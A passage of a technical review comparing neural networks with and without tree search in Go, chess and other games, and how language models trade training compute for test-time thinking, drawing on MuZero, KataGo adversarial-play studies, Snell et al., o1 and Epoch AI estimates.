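| Transformer trained on the best move | 1,467 | 20.8 |
| The same with 100 simulations of MCTS | 1,469 | 20.7 |
| Transformer trained to score every move | 1,521 | 24.3 |
| DiffuSearch | 1,995 | 58.5 |
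| Stockfish (the teacher) | 2,689 | 99.1 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that a network of this kind is a viable alternative to explicit search, but the second row suggests only that DiffuSearch beat a search with poor guidance. A hundred simulations improved the transformer by two points, whereas 400 simulations improved Leela's policy by 566. The value network that guided the transformer's search was poor, with a rating of only 1,078 when it chose moves by itself, and Ye and colleagues suggest that its errors accumulated. Nobody has yet compared DiffuSearch with a well-guided search, and it remains almost 700 points below its teacher.

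Most of DiffuSearch's gain came from learning how moves change the board, and very little from learning what good players would do next. With a smaller training set, the plain transformer chose Stockfish's move in 22.1 per cent of positions, and a version of DiffuSearch that predicted future moves but not the positions between them did so in 15.1 per cent. Including the positions raised accuracy to 41.3 per cent. Accuracy still reached 39.5 per cent when the future moves in the training data were random legal moves, as long as the positions followed from them correctly. This is evidence against the idea that DiffuSearch mainly follows the best line, and it suggests that predicting how the board changes teaches the network something useful about the current position.

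The network's predicted lines also become unreliable quickly. With the smaller training set, only about half of the fourth moves in these lines were legal, though more data improved this considerably.

### Ladders in Go

The ladder is a simple Go tactic that separates calculating a sequence of moves from judging a pattern. A player captures a group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it, which are called its liberties. A group with one liberty left can be captured on the next move. In a ladder, the defender keeps extending the group to gain a liberty, and the attacker keeps taking it away.

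The coordinates give each point's column and row, counted from the lower left corner of the board. White has a stone at (3,3), and Black has stones at (2,3), (3,2), (4,2) and (3,4). The white stone's only liberty is (4,3).

| Player | Move | White's liberties afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| White | (4,3) | (5,3) and (4,4) |
| Black | (5,3) | (4,4) |
| White | (4,4) | (5,4) and (4,5) |
| Black | (4,5) | (5,4) |
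| White | (5,4) | (6,4) and (5,5) |
| Black | (6,4) | (5,5) |

In a ladder, the white stones climb diagonally across the board. On an empty board of 19 by 19 points, White's 31st extension reaches the far edge with one liberty in the corner, and Black's next move captures the whole chain, 62 moves after the ladder began. If White already has a stone at (10,10), however, White's 13th extension connects to it and the chain has three liberties. Black can't fill two at once, so White escapes and Black is left with a string of weak stones. The right decision at the start therefore depends on a single distant stone whose effect appears only 25 moves later.

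The search tree for a ladder is deep but narrow. MCTS needs at least 62 simulations, all on the same line, to follow this ladder to the capture. A search with 1,600 simulations can do this, provided the policy gives the forced moves a high probability and the value estimates along the way don't steer the search toward other moves.

In principle, a network can take the same shortcut as human players and check whether a stone lies in the ladder's path. A convolutional network with 40 layers is deep enough to connect opposite corners of the board, but it still has to learn the rule and its many exceptions for stones near the path. Silver and colleagues remarked that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders much later in training than they expected, although ladders are among the first things human beginners learn.

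Engine designers have often given networks the results of ladder searches instead of waiting for them to learn ladders. The original AlphaGo's policy network received two inputs for each point on the board, showing whether a move there would capture stones in a ladder or escape from one. An ordinary program computed these inputs by playing through the ladder, so the network that beat Pachi "without search" still relied on the results of a ladder search. KataGo also computes ladders separately and feeds the results to its network, as its developer David Wu describes in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), whereas AlphaGo Zero's raw network received no ladder inputs.

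### Errors that search repairs and errors it inherits

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* tested how much search it takes to undo a network's mistake. It ran the full Leela engine on all 8,648 forgotten chess puzzles with different node limits and counted how often the engine played the right first move. It also tested a version of the engine that took its policy from one layer earlier, before the last layer had lowered the solution's ranking.

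| Nodes per move | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal network (%) | 0 | 53.7 | 78.3 | 92.0 | 97.8 | 99.1 |
| Policy from one layer earlier (%) | 43.7 | 75.3 | 86.4 | 94.8 | 98.6 | 99.3 |

The normal network initially solves none of the puzzles because the study selected ones that it fails. Searching eight nodes is enough for it to solve more than half. The last layer's mistake raises the search needed to solve three quarters of the puzzles from 8 nodes to about 32, but it makes little difference when the search budget is large.

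Search works so well here because the value output is usually right where the policy output is wrong. In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the value output was higher for the position after the solution than for the position after the network's chosen move. The policy also gave the solution a median probability of 16 per cent, so the search tried it early. Puzzles whose solution came first in no layer may well need more search.

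In 49 puzzles, the search that generates training targets visited another move more often than the solution. Stockfish confirmed that all 49 solutions win. In most of these puzzles, Leela's value output rated the position after the solution as losing, so the search soon turned to other moves. Searching more nodes helps in such a case only if the search reaches a later position that the value output rates correctly.

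The amount of search needed to correct a value network's error depends on how many moves ahead the search must look to reach positions the network evaluates correctly, and how many alternatives it must consider at each turn. If three moves look plausible at every turn, there are about 59,000 lines of ten moves and 3.5 billion lines of twenty. A ladder in Go has only one plausible move per turn, so a search can follow it even sixty moves deep. Errors are hardest for a search to correct when the value network stays wrong for many moves and several choices are reasonable along the way.

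Opponents can look for such errors deliberately. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The program played Go badly enough that human amateurs could beat it. Yet an early version won more than 99 per cent of its games when KataGo played without search, mainly by getting KataGo to pass before its territory was secure under the strict scoring rules that computers use.

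A later version exploited a more serious weakness. It let KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then slowly surrounded the resulting ring of KataGo's stones from outside. KataGo's value network rated the ring as safe until it was almost too late to save. Strong human players saw the danger much earlier. One member of the team learned the method and used it to beat top Go programs without a computer's help.

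Search gave KataGo little protection against this attack. The adversary won almost every game when KataGo played without search, and about 97 per cent when KataGo used about 4,000 simulations per move, enough for superhuman play against ordinary opponents. With 10 million simulations per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer, the adversary won roughly 70 per cent.

The adversary's lead shrank from about 600 Elo points to about 150 as KataGo's search grew by a factor of 2,400, so KataGo gained about 130 points for each tenfold increase in search. In ordinary play, AlphaGo Zero gained about 500 points per tenfold increase between no search and about 20,000 simulations. Only part of this difference is due to the attack, because the two search ranges differ and further increases in search generally add less strength. Even so, KataGo could not practically have overcome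 the attack by searching more.

If the fault is in the value network, retraining might fix it. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences: a KataGo network whose training included positions with such rings, a network trained against successive generations of adversaries, and a transformer instead of the usual convolutional network. The retrained networks coped better with attacks they had already met. But new adversaries trained against each program still won 91 per cent of their games against the first, 81 per cent against the second and 78 per cent against the transformer, and most of the reliable attacks were again variations on the surrounded ring. Since the transformer also failed, the results suggest that the weakness doesn't come from convolutional layers alone. All these programs learned from self-play, in which neither side has much reason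 to build such a ring, so their training games rarely included examples of how one ends.

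## Is search needed for playing, or only for training?

Search has three uses in a program like AlphaGo Zero. During training, it produces the visit shares (the fraction of search visits each move receives) that the policy network learns to predict. It also chooses the moves in the training games, which determines the positions the network learns from. After training, it chooses the moves in matches. Switching search off in a finished program tests only this last use, and a network could depend heavily on search in training yet need little of it in play.

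### Removing search from one job at a time

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, separated the three jobs in MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero. MuZero learns a model that predicts what a move will lead to and what reward it will bring, and it runs its tree search inside that model, so it doesn't need to be given the rules of a game. This lets it play video games and control simulated bodies as well as play board games.

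The researchers trained several versions of MuZero on eight tasks. Versions that did not use full search to compute training targets looked one move ahead instead, and those that did not use it to choose moves drew them from the policy output. Scores are scaled so that an untrained network gets 0 and full MuZero gets 100. A version that never used full search had a median score of 46.7. None of the versions in the table searched when tested.

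| Task | Search for targets only | Search for training moves only | Search for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Cheetah (making a simulated body run) | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Humanoid (making a simulated body stand) | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| Hero (Atari) | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man (Atari) | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Minipacman (a simplified version) | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
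| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Go on a 9×9 board | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

When search was used for both jobs in training, the median network kept about 90 per cent of full MuZero's score when it played without search. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that search is most useful during learning, and that searching during play helped greatly only in Acrobot and Go.

In Sokoban, full MuZero solved 97 per cent of the levels and the network alone solved 85 per cent. These solve rates understate the importance of search, because the network alone failed about five times as many levels. In Go, full MuZero searched 150 simulations per move and won 72 per cent of its games against Pachi, which ran 10,000 simulations. The network alone won 40 per cent. By the Elo formula, the gap is about 235 points. Both versions of MuZero chose moves at random, the full version in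 proportion to search visits and the network alone according to the policy's probabilities, so the gap might differ if each always played its first choice.

Searching more during play than in training didn't help much. On the seven tasks other than Go, the median score with 625 simulations was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the usual 10 to 50, possibly because errors in the learned model add up over longer sequences of moves. Even when the search used the real simulator instead of the learned model, extra simulations added only about two points. A search that tried every move without guidance from the policy did far worse than no search. The value network was probably inaccurate for positions that follow from unlikely moves, because such positions were rare in its training data.

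Other work also suggests that the benefit of search depends on the task. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) reports that search inside the learned model improved on the policy in two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in the Atari game Breakout. In *Muesli*, Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021) matched MuZero's results on Atari games with a program that took its actions directly from the policy network and did no deep search, so deep search seems unnecessary in those games even for training.

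### How little search can a network learn from?

Hamrick and colleagues also limited the depth of the search used in training. Searching two moves ahead was enough to train reasonably good policies, even in Sokoban and Go, although deeper searches produced stronger Go networks.

However, a search with very few simulations can make a network worse. *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three moves whose true values are 0, 0 and 1. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so a move drawn from the policy is worth 0.2 on average. A two-simulation search that tries the two most probable moves finds only moves worth 0 and has to play one of them. A network trained on that choice would learn to ignore the good move.

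Their program, Gumbel MuZero, avoids this by choosing at random which moves to try. It adds a random number g(a), drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each move's probability, and tries the moves with the highest totals. Taking the single highest total is equivalent to drawing one move from the policy. Taking the top two is equivalent to drawing two different moves. The program evaluates the moves it has drawn and plays the one with the highest

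g(a) + log P(a) + f(Q(a))

where Q(a) is the value found and f is an increasing function. Without the last term, it would play exactly the move that the policy would have drawn. The last term can only replace that move with one of equal or higher value, so the average result can't get worse as long as the values are correct. In the example, the good move is among the two tried 49 per cent of the time, which raises the average from 0.2 to as much as 0.49, depending on how much weight f gives to the values.

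Visit shares make poor training targets when a search visits only two moves. Danihelka and colleagues calculate the target from the values instead. A visited move gains probability if it turned out better than the policy's average and loses it if worse. An unvisited move counts as average.

In 9×9 Go, ordinary MuZero failed to learn when trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, whereas Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with two. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) reports a similar result for a number puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. But these results don't show that a network can play well without search. Danihelka and colleagues tested the strength of every Go program with 800 simulations per move, including the one trained with two.

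The guarantee also fails if the values are wrong. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) lists reliable value estimates among its conditions, and KataGo's value network did not provide them in the positions with surrounded rings.

*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) studies how much one round of search can improve a policy. With unlimited computation, the best improvement is perfect play. A real search covers only some positions and relies on value estimates for everything beyond them. If those estimates are exact, solving the covered part of the game is at least as good as looking one move ahead, but it may fall short of the best possible choice.

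In practice the estimates are noisy. Gumbel MuZero multiplies each move's probability by exp(A/η), where A is the move's estimated advantage over the policy's average and η is the same for every move in a position. Oren and colleagues instead made η larger for moves whose estimates are less certain, so the estimate for a move with few visits changes the policy less.

On 9×9 Go with 64 simulations per move, programs trained with the new rule averaged 108 Elo points stronger than those trained with the old one. The lead grew to 277 points when the network had an additional output that estimated the value of each move. To test search separately from training, the researchers also ran every version with the same networks. The new rule with the additional output was strongest at every search budget, in both Go and chess. Without that output, the new rule did not beat the old one at the smallest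 budgets. These results show that the strength search adds to the raw network depends on how a program uses its simulations as well as on how many it has, but they don't measure that added strength because they only compare different kinds of search.

### Does the network catch up with its own search?

As in expert iteration, a raw network can overtake the searching player it was trained on and still lose to itself with search. At the rates Jones measured in Hex, searching 64 nodes adds about 770 Elo points. A raw network with 34 times the training would match a less-trained network of the same size that searches 64 nodes. But the more-trained network would also gain about 770 points from searching 64 nodes, and without search it would score about 1 per cent against itself with search.

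In this calculation, the gap between the network alone and the network with search stays the same however long training continues. The formula that Villalobos and Atkinson fitted to their Hex data also keeps the gap constant, so its fit is only indirect evidence that the gap doesn't change.

Comparisons of older and newer programs give conflicting answers. The table uses the ratings reported earlier for Go and chess.

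| Programs compared | Elo gained without search | Elo gained with search | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go: AlphaGo (2016) to AlphaGo Zero | 1,538 | 2,295 | +757 |
| Chess: AlphaZero to Leela's T82 | 515 | 388 | −127 |
| Chess: Leela's convolutional network to the Chessformer | 278 | 105–112 | about −170 |

The gap grew in Go and shrank in chess, but neither trend is due to training alone. AlphaGo Zero ran on faster chips and used a different search than AlphaGo, and in chess, draws narrow the rating differences between the strongest players.

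A better test would be to rate networks saved at intervals during a single training run, each with and without search. The Go training curves in Danihelka et al. and Oren et al. cover only players that use search, so they can't settle the question.

The gap should eventually shrink in any game where the player with search gets close to perfect, since only the raw network then has much room left to improve. MuZero was already near that point in Sokoban, with 3 per cent of the levels unsolved. Earlier in training, the gap could grow if the value output improves faster than the policy output, because search uses both while the raw network plays from the policy alone. For Go on the full board, it is hard to predict when the gap would start to shrink, because the distance to perfect play is unknown.

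### Strong programs without a tree search

Some of the strongest game-playing programs never used tree search. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level in StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2. In both games, players act continuously, choose from many possible actions and see only part of the map.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) obtained a similar result with little compute in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. Generals.io is a real-time strategy game in which players see only part of the board. They trained a transformer through self-play for seven days on four GPUs, with a reward based only on winning or losing. The transformer finished first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month test on the public server and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

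These programs show that a network can surpass people in a complicated game without search in either training or play, though search might still have helped. Human players in a real-time game have little time to calculate, so beating them is a weaker test than beating a program that searches well.

Stratego is turn-based, so a program has time to search, but hidden information makes searching difficult. Players arrange their armies in secret, and a piece's rank usually stays hidden until it fights. DeepMind's DeepNash learned the game by self-play and used no search. According to *Stratego Master*, it trained for a fixed number of steps against a reference version that kept its strategy stable, then replaced the reference with its latest weights, and repeated this until the reference stopped changing. The aim was an equilibrium strategy, which Google DeepMind (2022) describes as very hard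 to exploit. DeepNash won 97.1 per cent of 800 games against other programs and 84 per cent of its games against human experts on the Gravon website, where it ranked third in April 2022.

DeepNash's developers told Popular Science that they could not use existing search methods for games with either open or hidden information (*Here's how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego*). A Texas hold'em program can keep a probability for each hand its opponent might hold, because there are only 1,326 two-card hands. A Stratego player can choose from about 10^33 starting arrangements (chrisg777, 2025, notes on a lecture by Samuel Sokota), which is far too many to list.

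Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues later found a way to add search in Stratego. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (2025) reports play far above that of the best humans, after training that cost a few thousand dollars, compared with millions for earlier attempts. A retitled version, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), calls the program Ataraxos and reports that the same techniques produced leading programs for the card games Hanabi and dou dizhu.

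DeepNash therefore lacked search because of the methods available in 2022, not because Stratego makes search impossible. Ataraxos used new self-play methods as well as search, so its advantage over earlier programs can't be credited to search alone.

### Which games reward search in play?

Search helps most where one wrong move can decide the result, as in Sokoban. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the balance in chess can also change suddenly, for instance when a player loses the queen. A simulated cheetah can usually correct a slightly bad step with the next one, and the network controlling it kept 95 per cent of its score without search.

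The program also needs an accurate way to predict what its moves will lead to. Chess and Go programs have exact rules and see the whole board. MuZero relies on a learned model, whose errors can grow with every step, and a Stratego program has to allow for pieces it can't identify. Search also has to be fast enough for the game, since a five-second search is useless to a player who has to act several times a second.

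Hamrick and colleagues tested whether search helps in unfamiliar situations by training agents on 5, 10 or 100 Minipacman mazes and moving them to new ones. Search with the learned model helped very slightly. Search with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes. Even then, they scored much lower than agents trained directly on the new kind of maze. The search depended on policy and value outputs that were themselves unreliable in the new mazes.

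Acrobot doesn't fit this account well. It has no opponent and its motion is smooth, yet the network lost two thirds of its score without search. An upright double pendulum falls after small errors, and the task rarely gives rewards, so precise control may matter more in Acrobot than in the other physical tasks. Hamrick and colleagues did not test this explanation. They suspect that many standard test environments require less reasoning than people assume. If so, averages over such tasks would understate the value of search for harder problems.

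## Do language models trade training for thinking time in the same way?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and runs the whole network for each token. Even a short reply therefore takes many forward passes, unlike a move by a Go network without search. Villalobos and Atkinson use the rule of thumb that one pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter of the network, while training takes about six per parameter for every token of training text. Test-time compute therefore grows with both the number of tokens a model writes and the size of the model.

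### How a language model spends test-time compute

Reasoning models spend their extra tokens on a chain of thought. The model can write down an intermediate result, correct a mistake and start again with another method, so a long chain may contain something like a search. But the chain is a single sequence of text, and nothing outside it counts how often the model has tried each option or averages the results, as MCTS does.

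Another approach is to ask the model the same question many times and keep one of the answers. If the program can check answers with little computation, for instance by running code against tests, one correct attempt is enough. A model that solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. A better-trained model that solves it in 10 per cent of attempts needs only 10 for about the same chance. Without a checker, the program can pick the most common answer, but more attempts help only if the model gives the right answer more often than any other. If it gives the right answer 20 per cent of the time and one wrong answer 30 per cent of the time, a vote over many attempts will almost always pick the wrong one.

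Independent samples each start again from the question, so they don't form a tree. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, tested methods that do branch. They trained a second model, a process reward model, to estimate after each step how likely the solution is to end in the right answer. This model serves as the value network, and the language model serves as the policy network. In a beam search with a budget of 16 and a width of 4, the program samples 16 first steps, keeps the 4 with the highest scores, samples 4 continuations of each, and repeats this until the solutions are complete. Lookahead search also generates a few steps beyond each candidate step before scoring it. Snell and colleagues describe it as a special case of MCTS with the random exploration removed.

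On 500 high-school competition problems from the MATH benchmark, lookahead search, the method closest to AlphaGo Zero's search, generally solved fewer problems than the other methods with the same budget. Beam search solved the most at small budgets but often solved fewer than independent sampling at large ones. Snell and colleagues blame errors in the reward model. Searching harder for high scores also turned up more bad solutions that happened to score well, such as ones that ended in repetitive steps or stopped after one or two. An inaccurate value network causes the same problem in Go search.

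A model can also get feedback from outside tools, for example by running its code, reading the error message and revising. Li and Shi (2026), in *Interaction Scaling*, compared this with longer reasoning and repeated sampling at equal token budgets, using Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, on 15 hard programming tasks. Both alternatives levelled off as the budget grew. Sampling reached only 86.7 per cent, the equivalent of 13 tasks, even though the study used the real tests to pick the best sample. When the model instead revised its code repeatedly after being told which test had failed, it solved all 15 tasks in each of three runs.

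Li and Shi attribute the plateau to a lack of new information, since more text from the same weights can only rearrange what the model already has. That can't be the whole explanation, because AlphaGo Zero's search also uses fixed weights and known rules, yet it adds more than 2,000 Elo points by working out the consequences of moves. The experiment also favoured the loop, because the same tests gave it feedback and scored it.

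### Epoch AI's estimates by technique

In the study where they fitted curves to Hex, Villalobos and Atkinson also estimated how much less training a language model would need if it used more compute at test time. Their main sampling data came from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests. The last column of the table gives their estimates as the exchange rate used for Hex, where Jones found a factor of 15.

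| Technique | Training compute | Test-time compute | Exchange rate per tenfold training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many samples, every one checked | 1,000 times less | 1,000,000 times more | 100 |
| Many samples, ten answers submitted | 10 times less | 28 times more | 28 |
| Smaller model, more training text | 16 times more | 5 times less | 4 |

When checking answers takes little compute, sampling can replace a great deal of training, but offsetting each tenfold cut in training takes 100 times as many samples. This estimate is also the least certain, because it extends a fitted curve over twice the range of the data. In similar data from Google's Minerva model on mathematics problems, extra samples eventually stopped helping, even when a single correct answer among them counted as success.

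Villalobos and Atkinson gave no figure for chain of thought. In 2023 a model usually either wrote a chain of thought or didn't, so they had no quantity to vary. They found that accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of nodes in Tree-of-Thoughts, a method that resembles MCTS and searches over branching chains of reasoning.

The exchange rate determines how a company should divide its compute between training and use, by the same calculation as for Hex. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives the general rule. If ten times as much training compute reduces the test-time compute needed by a factor of 10^α, total compute is lowest when a share α/(1 + α) of it goes to training. That share is 54 per cent at Jones's rate for Hex, and between 37 and 67 per cent at the rates in the table. Training and use should therefore take roughly equal amounts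 of compute over a wide range of exchange rates.

Epoch AI compared this with a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers were then training models on about 10 trillion tokens, and training on a token takes three times as much compute as generating one, so training and generation used similar amounts of compute. The amounts would also be similar if companies had chosen their budgets for other reasons, so the match is only weak evidence for the estimated exchange rates.

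### Extra thinking against a larger model

Snell and colleagues gave a small version of Google's PaLM 2 extra test-time compute and compared it with a model about 14 times larger that answered each question once. Both models used the same total compute, including training.

Suppose that both models train on X tokens and that answering every question once takes Y tokens. The larger model uses 14 times as much compute in training and 14 times as much in answering. The small model can spend everything it saved in training on its answers, so by the rule of thumb above it can write

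14 + 39 · X/Y

times as many tokens per question. If the answers take a tenth as many tokens as training (Y = X/10), that is about 400 times as many. If Y equals X it is 53 times, and if Y is ten times X it is only 18.

When the models had few questions to answer, extra thinking was often a better use of compute than a larger model. As the number of questions grew, extra thinking remained better on easy questions, but the larger model did better on hard ones. On the hardest fifth of the questions, extra thinking helped very little with any method.

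The exchange rate therefore varied with difficulty even for one pair of models on one benchmark. On easy questions, the small model stayed ahead as its allowance fell towards 14 times, which is close to a one-for-one trade. On the hardest questions, it so rarely produced a correct solution that a vote or a reward model had few to select.

Revising earlier answers also helped, but the small model turned about 38 per cent of its correct answers into wrong ones at the next revision. The program therefore had to choose among all the versions instead of taking the last.

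This comparison is a limited measure of the exchange rate between training and thinking time. Snell and colleagues adapted the number and type of attempts to each question's difficulty, which they estimated from 2,048 samples per question, and they left that compute out of the totals. They also gave the larger model no extra thinking time, so the experiment can't show whether more training makes each additional token of thinking more or less useful.

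### What OpenAI's o1 charts measure

OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). It had used reinforcement learning to train the model to write long chains of thought. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems with one sample each. A vote among 64 samples raised this to 83 per cent, and using a learned scoring function to pick the best of 1,000 samples raised it to 93 per cent.

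Two charts plotted o1's AIME accuracy against training compute and thinking compute, on logarithmic compute axes without numbers. *How Well Does RL Scale?*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, works out that each chart covered a hundredfold increase in compute. That increase raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 per cent when applied to thinking, and from about 33 to 66 per cent when applied to training. At those rates, a tenfold increase in training compute replaces only about a threefold increase in thinking compute, whereas in Hex it replaces a 15-fold increase.

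However, the two figures measure different kinds of training. A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token in a large amount of text, and then trained with reinforcement learning. As Epoch AI argues in *How far can reasoning models scale*, the training axis in OpenAI's o1 figure must refer to reinforcement learning alone, because otherwise OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 with highly incomplete pretraining.

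How much training compute it takes to reduce thinking depends heavily on how much reinforcement learning already uses. In Ord's example, reinforcement learning starts at 1 per cent of pretraining compute. Increasing it tenfold adds only about 9 per cent to total training compute, yet saves up to two thirds of the thinking. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5 for the same saving. The first reasoning models could therefore reduce thinking with little extra training compute, but further reductions require steadily more, provided each tenfold increase keeps saving the same proportion.

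Ord also estimates that matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. He assumes, citing Jones and Epoch AI, that a hundredfold increase in training is worth 1,000 times the test-time compute. Jones's rate for Hex gives about 230 times, which would lower the million to about 50,000. Both estimates are uncertain because they apply rates from other systems to language models.

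The slope may also change. Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), objects that Ord reads the slope from a few points on unlabelled axes, and that better training methods can make it steeper. In one study, a newer method of reinforcement learning had more than twice the slope of an older one, though at much smaller scales than o1. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that simple repeated sampling also produces nearly straight lines on a logarithmic axis, so the thinking chart alone can't show how much better o1 uses its compute than repeated sampling does.

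Another comparison suggests that reinforcement learning did more than substitute for thinking. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its starting point. He first estimated what Sonnet 3.7 would score if it wrote no more than the older model, and then estimated the further gain from longer chains of thought. The gains are in percentage points.

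| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longer chains used up to 30 times as many tokens. Without reinforcement learning, the older model might have gained little from writing chains that long, so most of the benefit came from combining the training with the longer chains.

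In Hex, the contributions of training and search were additive, but for these language models, training seems to have made thinking more useful. A user who wanted to save compute would benefit from the gains in the first column, which are much smaller than those in the other.

### The August 2026 analysis

Some proposals for regulating AI limit training compute. Ord (2025) argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that more test-time compute could undermine such limits, because a developer could train a smaller model and let it think for longer. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested this argument with public data in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. He wrote it during a fellowship with the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed banning training runs above 10^24 operations.

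The scores and token counts came from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs many models through the same benchmarks, and most of the training compute estimates came from Epoch AI. Ruiloba Portilla used four benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and AIME 2025. He grouped the runs by training compute, with each group spanning half an order of magnitude, and divided each group into bands by the number of tokens written. He then averaged the ten best scores in each band.

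Models with more training compute scored higher at any token budget. Models trained with around 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens across the whole GPQA Diamond benchmark to reach 70 per cent, while those trained with around 10^25 needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that cutting training compute by one order of magnitude requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more test-time compute, in line with the 2023 estimates.

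The two token counts don't give that result, because they differ by a factor of 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, and 1.4 orders of magnitude would be a factor of 25. Token counts also don't measure compute directly, since a smaller model uses less compute per token. Another rule of thumb from Villalobos and Atkinson is that the compute for one forward pass grows roughly with the square root of training compute, so a model with a tenth of the training compute would use about a third as much compute per token.

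| Measure | Orders of magnitude | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Test-time compute, as stated | 1.4 | 25 |
| Tokens, from the two counts | 1.16 | 14 |
| Compute, adjusted for model size | 0.66 | 4.5 |

The last row is a rough estimate, since individual models deviate widely from the square-root rule. If it is about right, making up for reduced training compute takes less extra test-time compute than Ruiloba Portilla concludes, so limits on training compute are somewhat easier to evade.

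The width of the groups adds more uncertainty. Two models from groups whose lower limits are a factor of ten apart can differ in training compute by a factor of about 3 to about 30. The models also come from different companies and years, with different data and different amounts of reinforcement learning. A model may need fewer tokens because of a better training method rather than more compute, so the ratio doesn't isolate the effect of adding training compute to one model.

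Ruiloba Portilla also found that scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens in every half-year of releases with enough data. That number generally rose over time, but the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens showed no consistent trend. He takes the plateaus as evidence that a fixed amount of training limits what thinking can achieve. But these curves also combine different models, so a low score in the highest token band may mean that models that use many tokens are often weak, not that a good model would stop improving if it used more. As he notes, the data also leave out repeated sampling and filtering, which might extend the gains.

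A better comparison in the same analysis uses two open models that OpenAI released on the same day. gpt-oss-20b uses 3.6 billion of its 21 billion parameters for each token, and gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion. The larger model was trained with nine times as much compute but needs only about 1.4 times as much per token, so token counts are a fair measure of test-time compute here. Users can set either model to low, medium or high reasoning effort.

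The larger model scored higher at every token budget, but which model gained more from extra thinking depended on the task. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests conversations with simulated customers, the smaller model gained more. The larger model tended to gain more than the smaller one on the harder benchmarks.

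Each slope rests on only two points, at low and high effort, so the factor of 5.15 could change considerably with more measurements. Still, the pattern fits Snell and colleagues' finding, from a different pair of models, that more thinking makes up for missing training mainly on easier tasks. In his discussion, Ruiloba Portilla writes that the substitution works best on harder, longer tasks, but his slopes suggest the opposite. If the larger model gains more from each increase in thinking, the smaller one falls further behind as both think longer.

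To measure the exchange rate between training and thinking, researchers could save one model at several stages of training, give every version the same reinforcement learning, and test each at many effort levels. The results would show whether the effects of training and thinking add, as in Hex, or whether more training increases the benefit of extra thinking. The gpt-oss pair has only two sizes, and OpenAI may have trained them differently in other respects.

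### Does expensive thinking become cheap?

If new abilities depend mainly on longer thinking, they could remain expensive however many people use them, as Ord expects. Epoch AI replies that the cost of a given result falls quickly after a model first achieves it. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Each token was more expensive, so the total cost fell only by a factor of about 3 in eight months, equivalent to a factor of about 5 a year.

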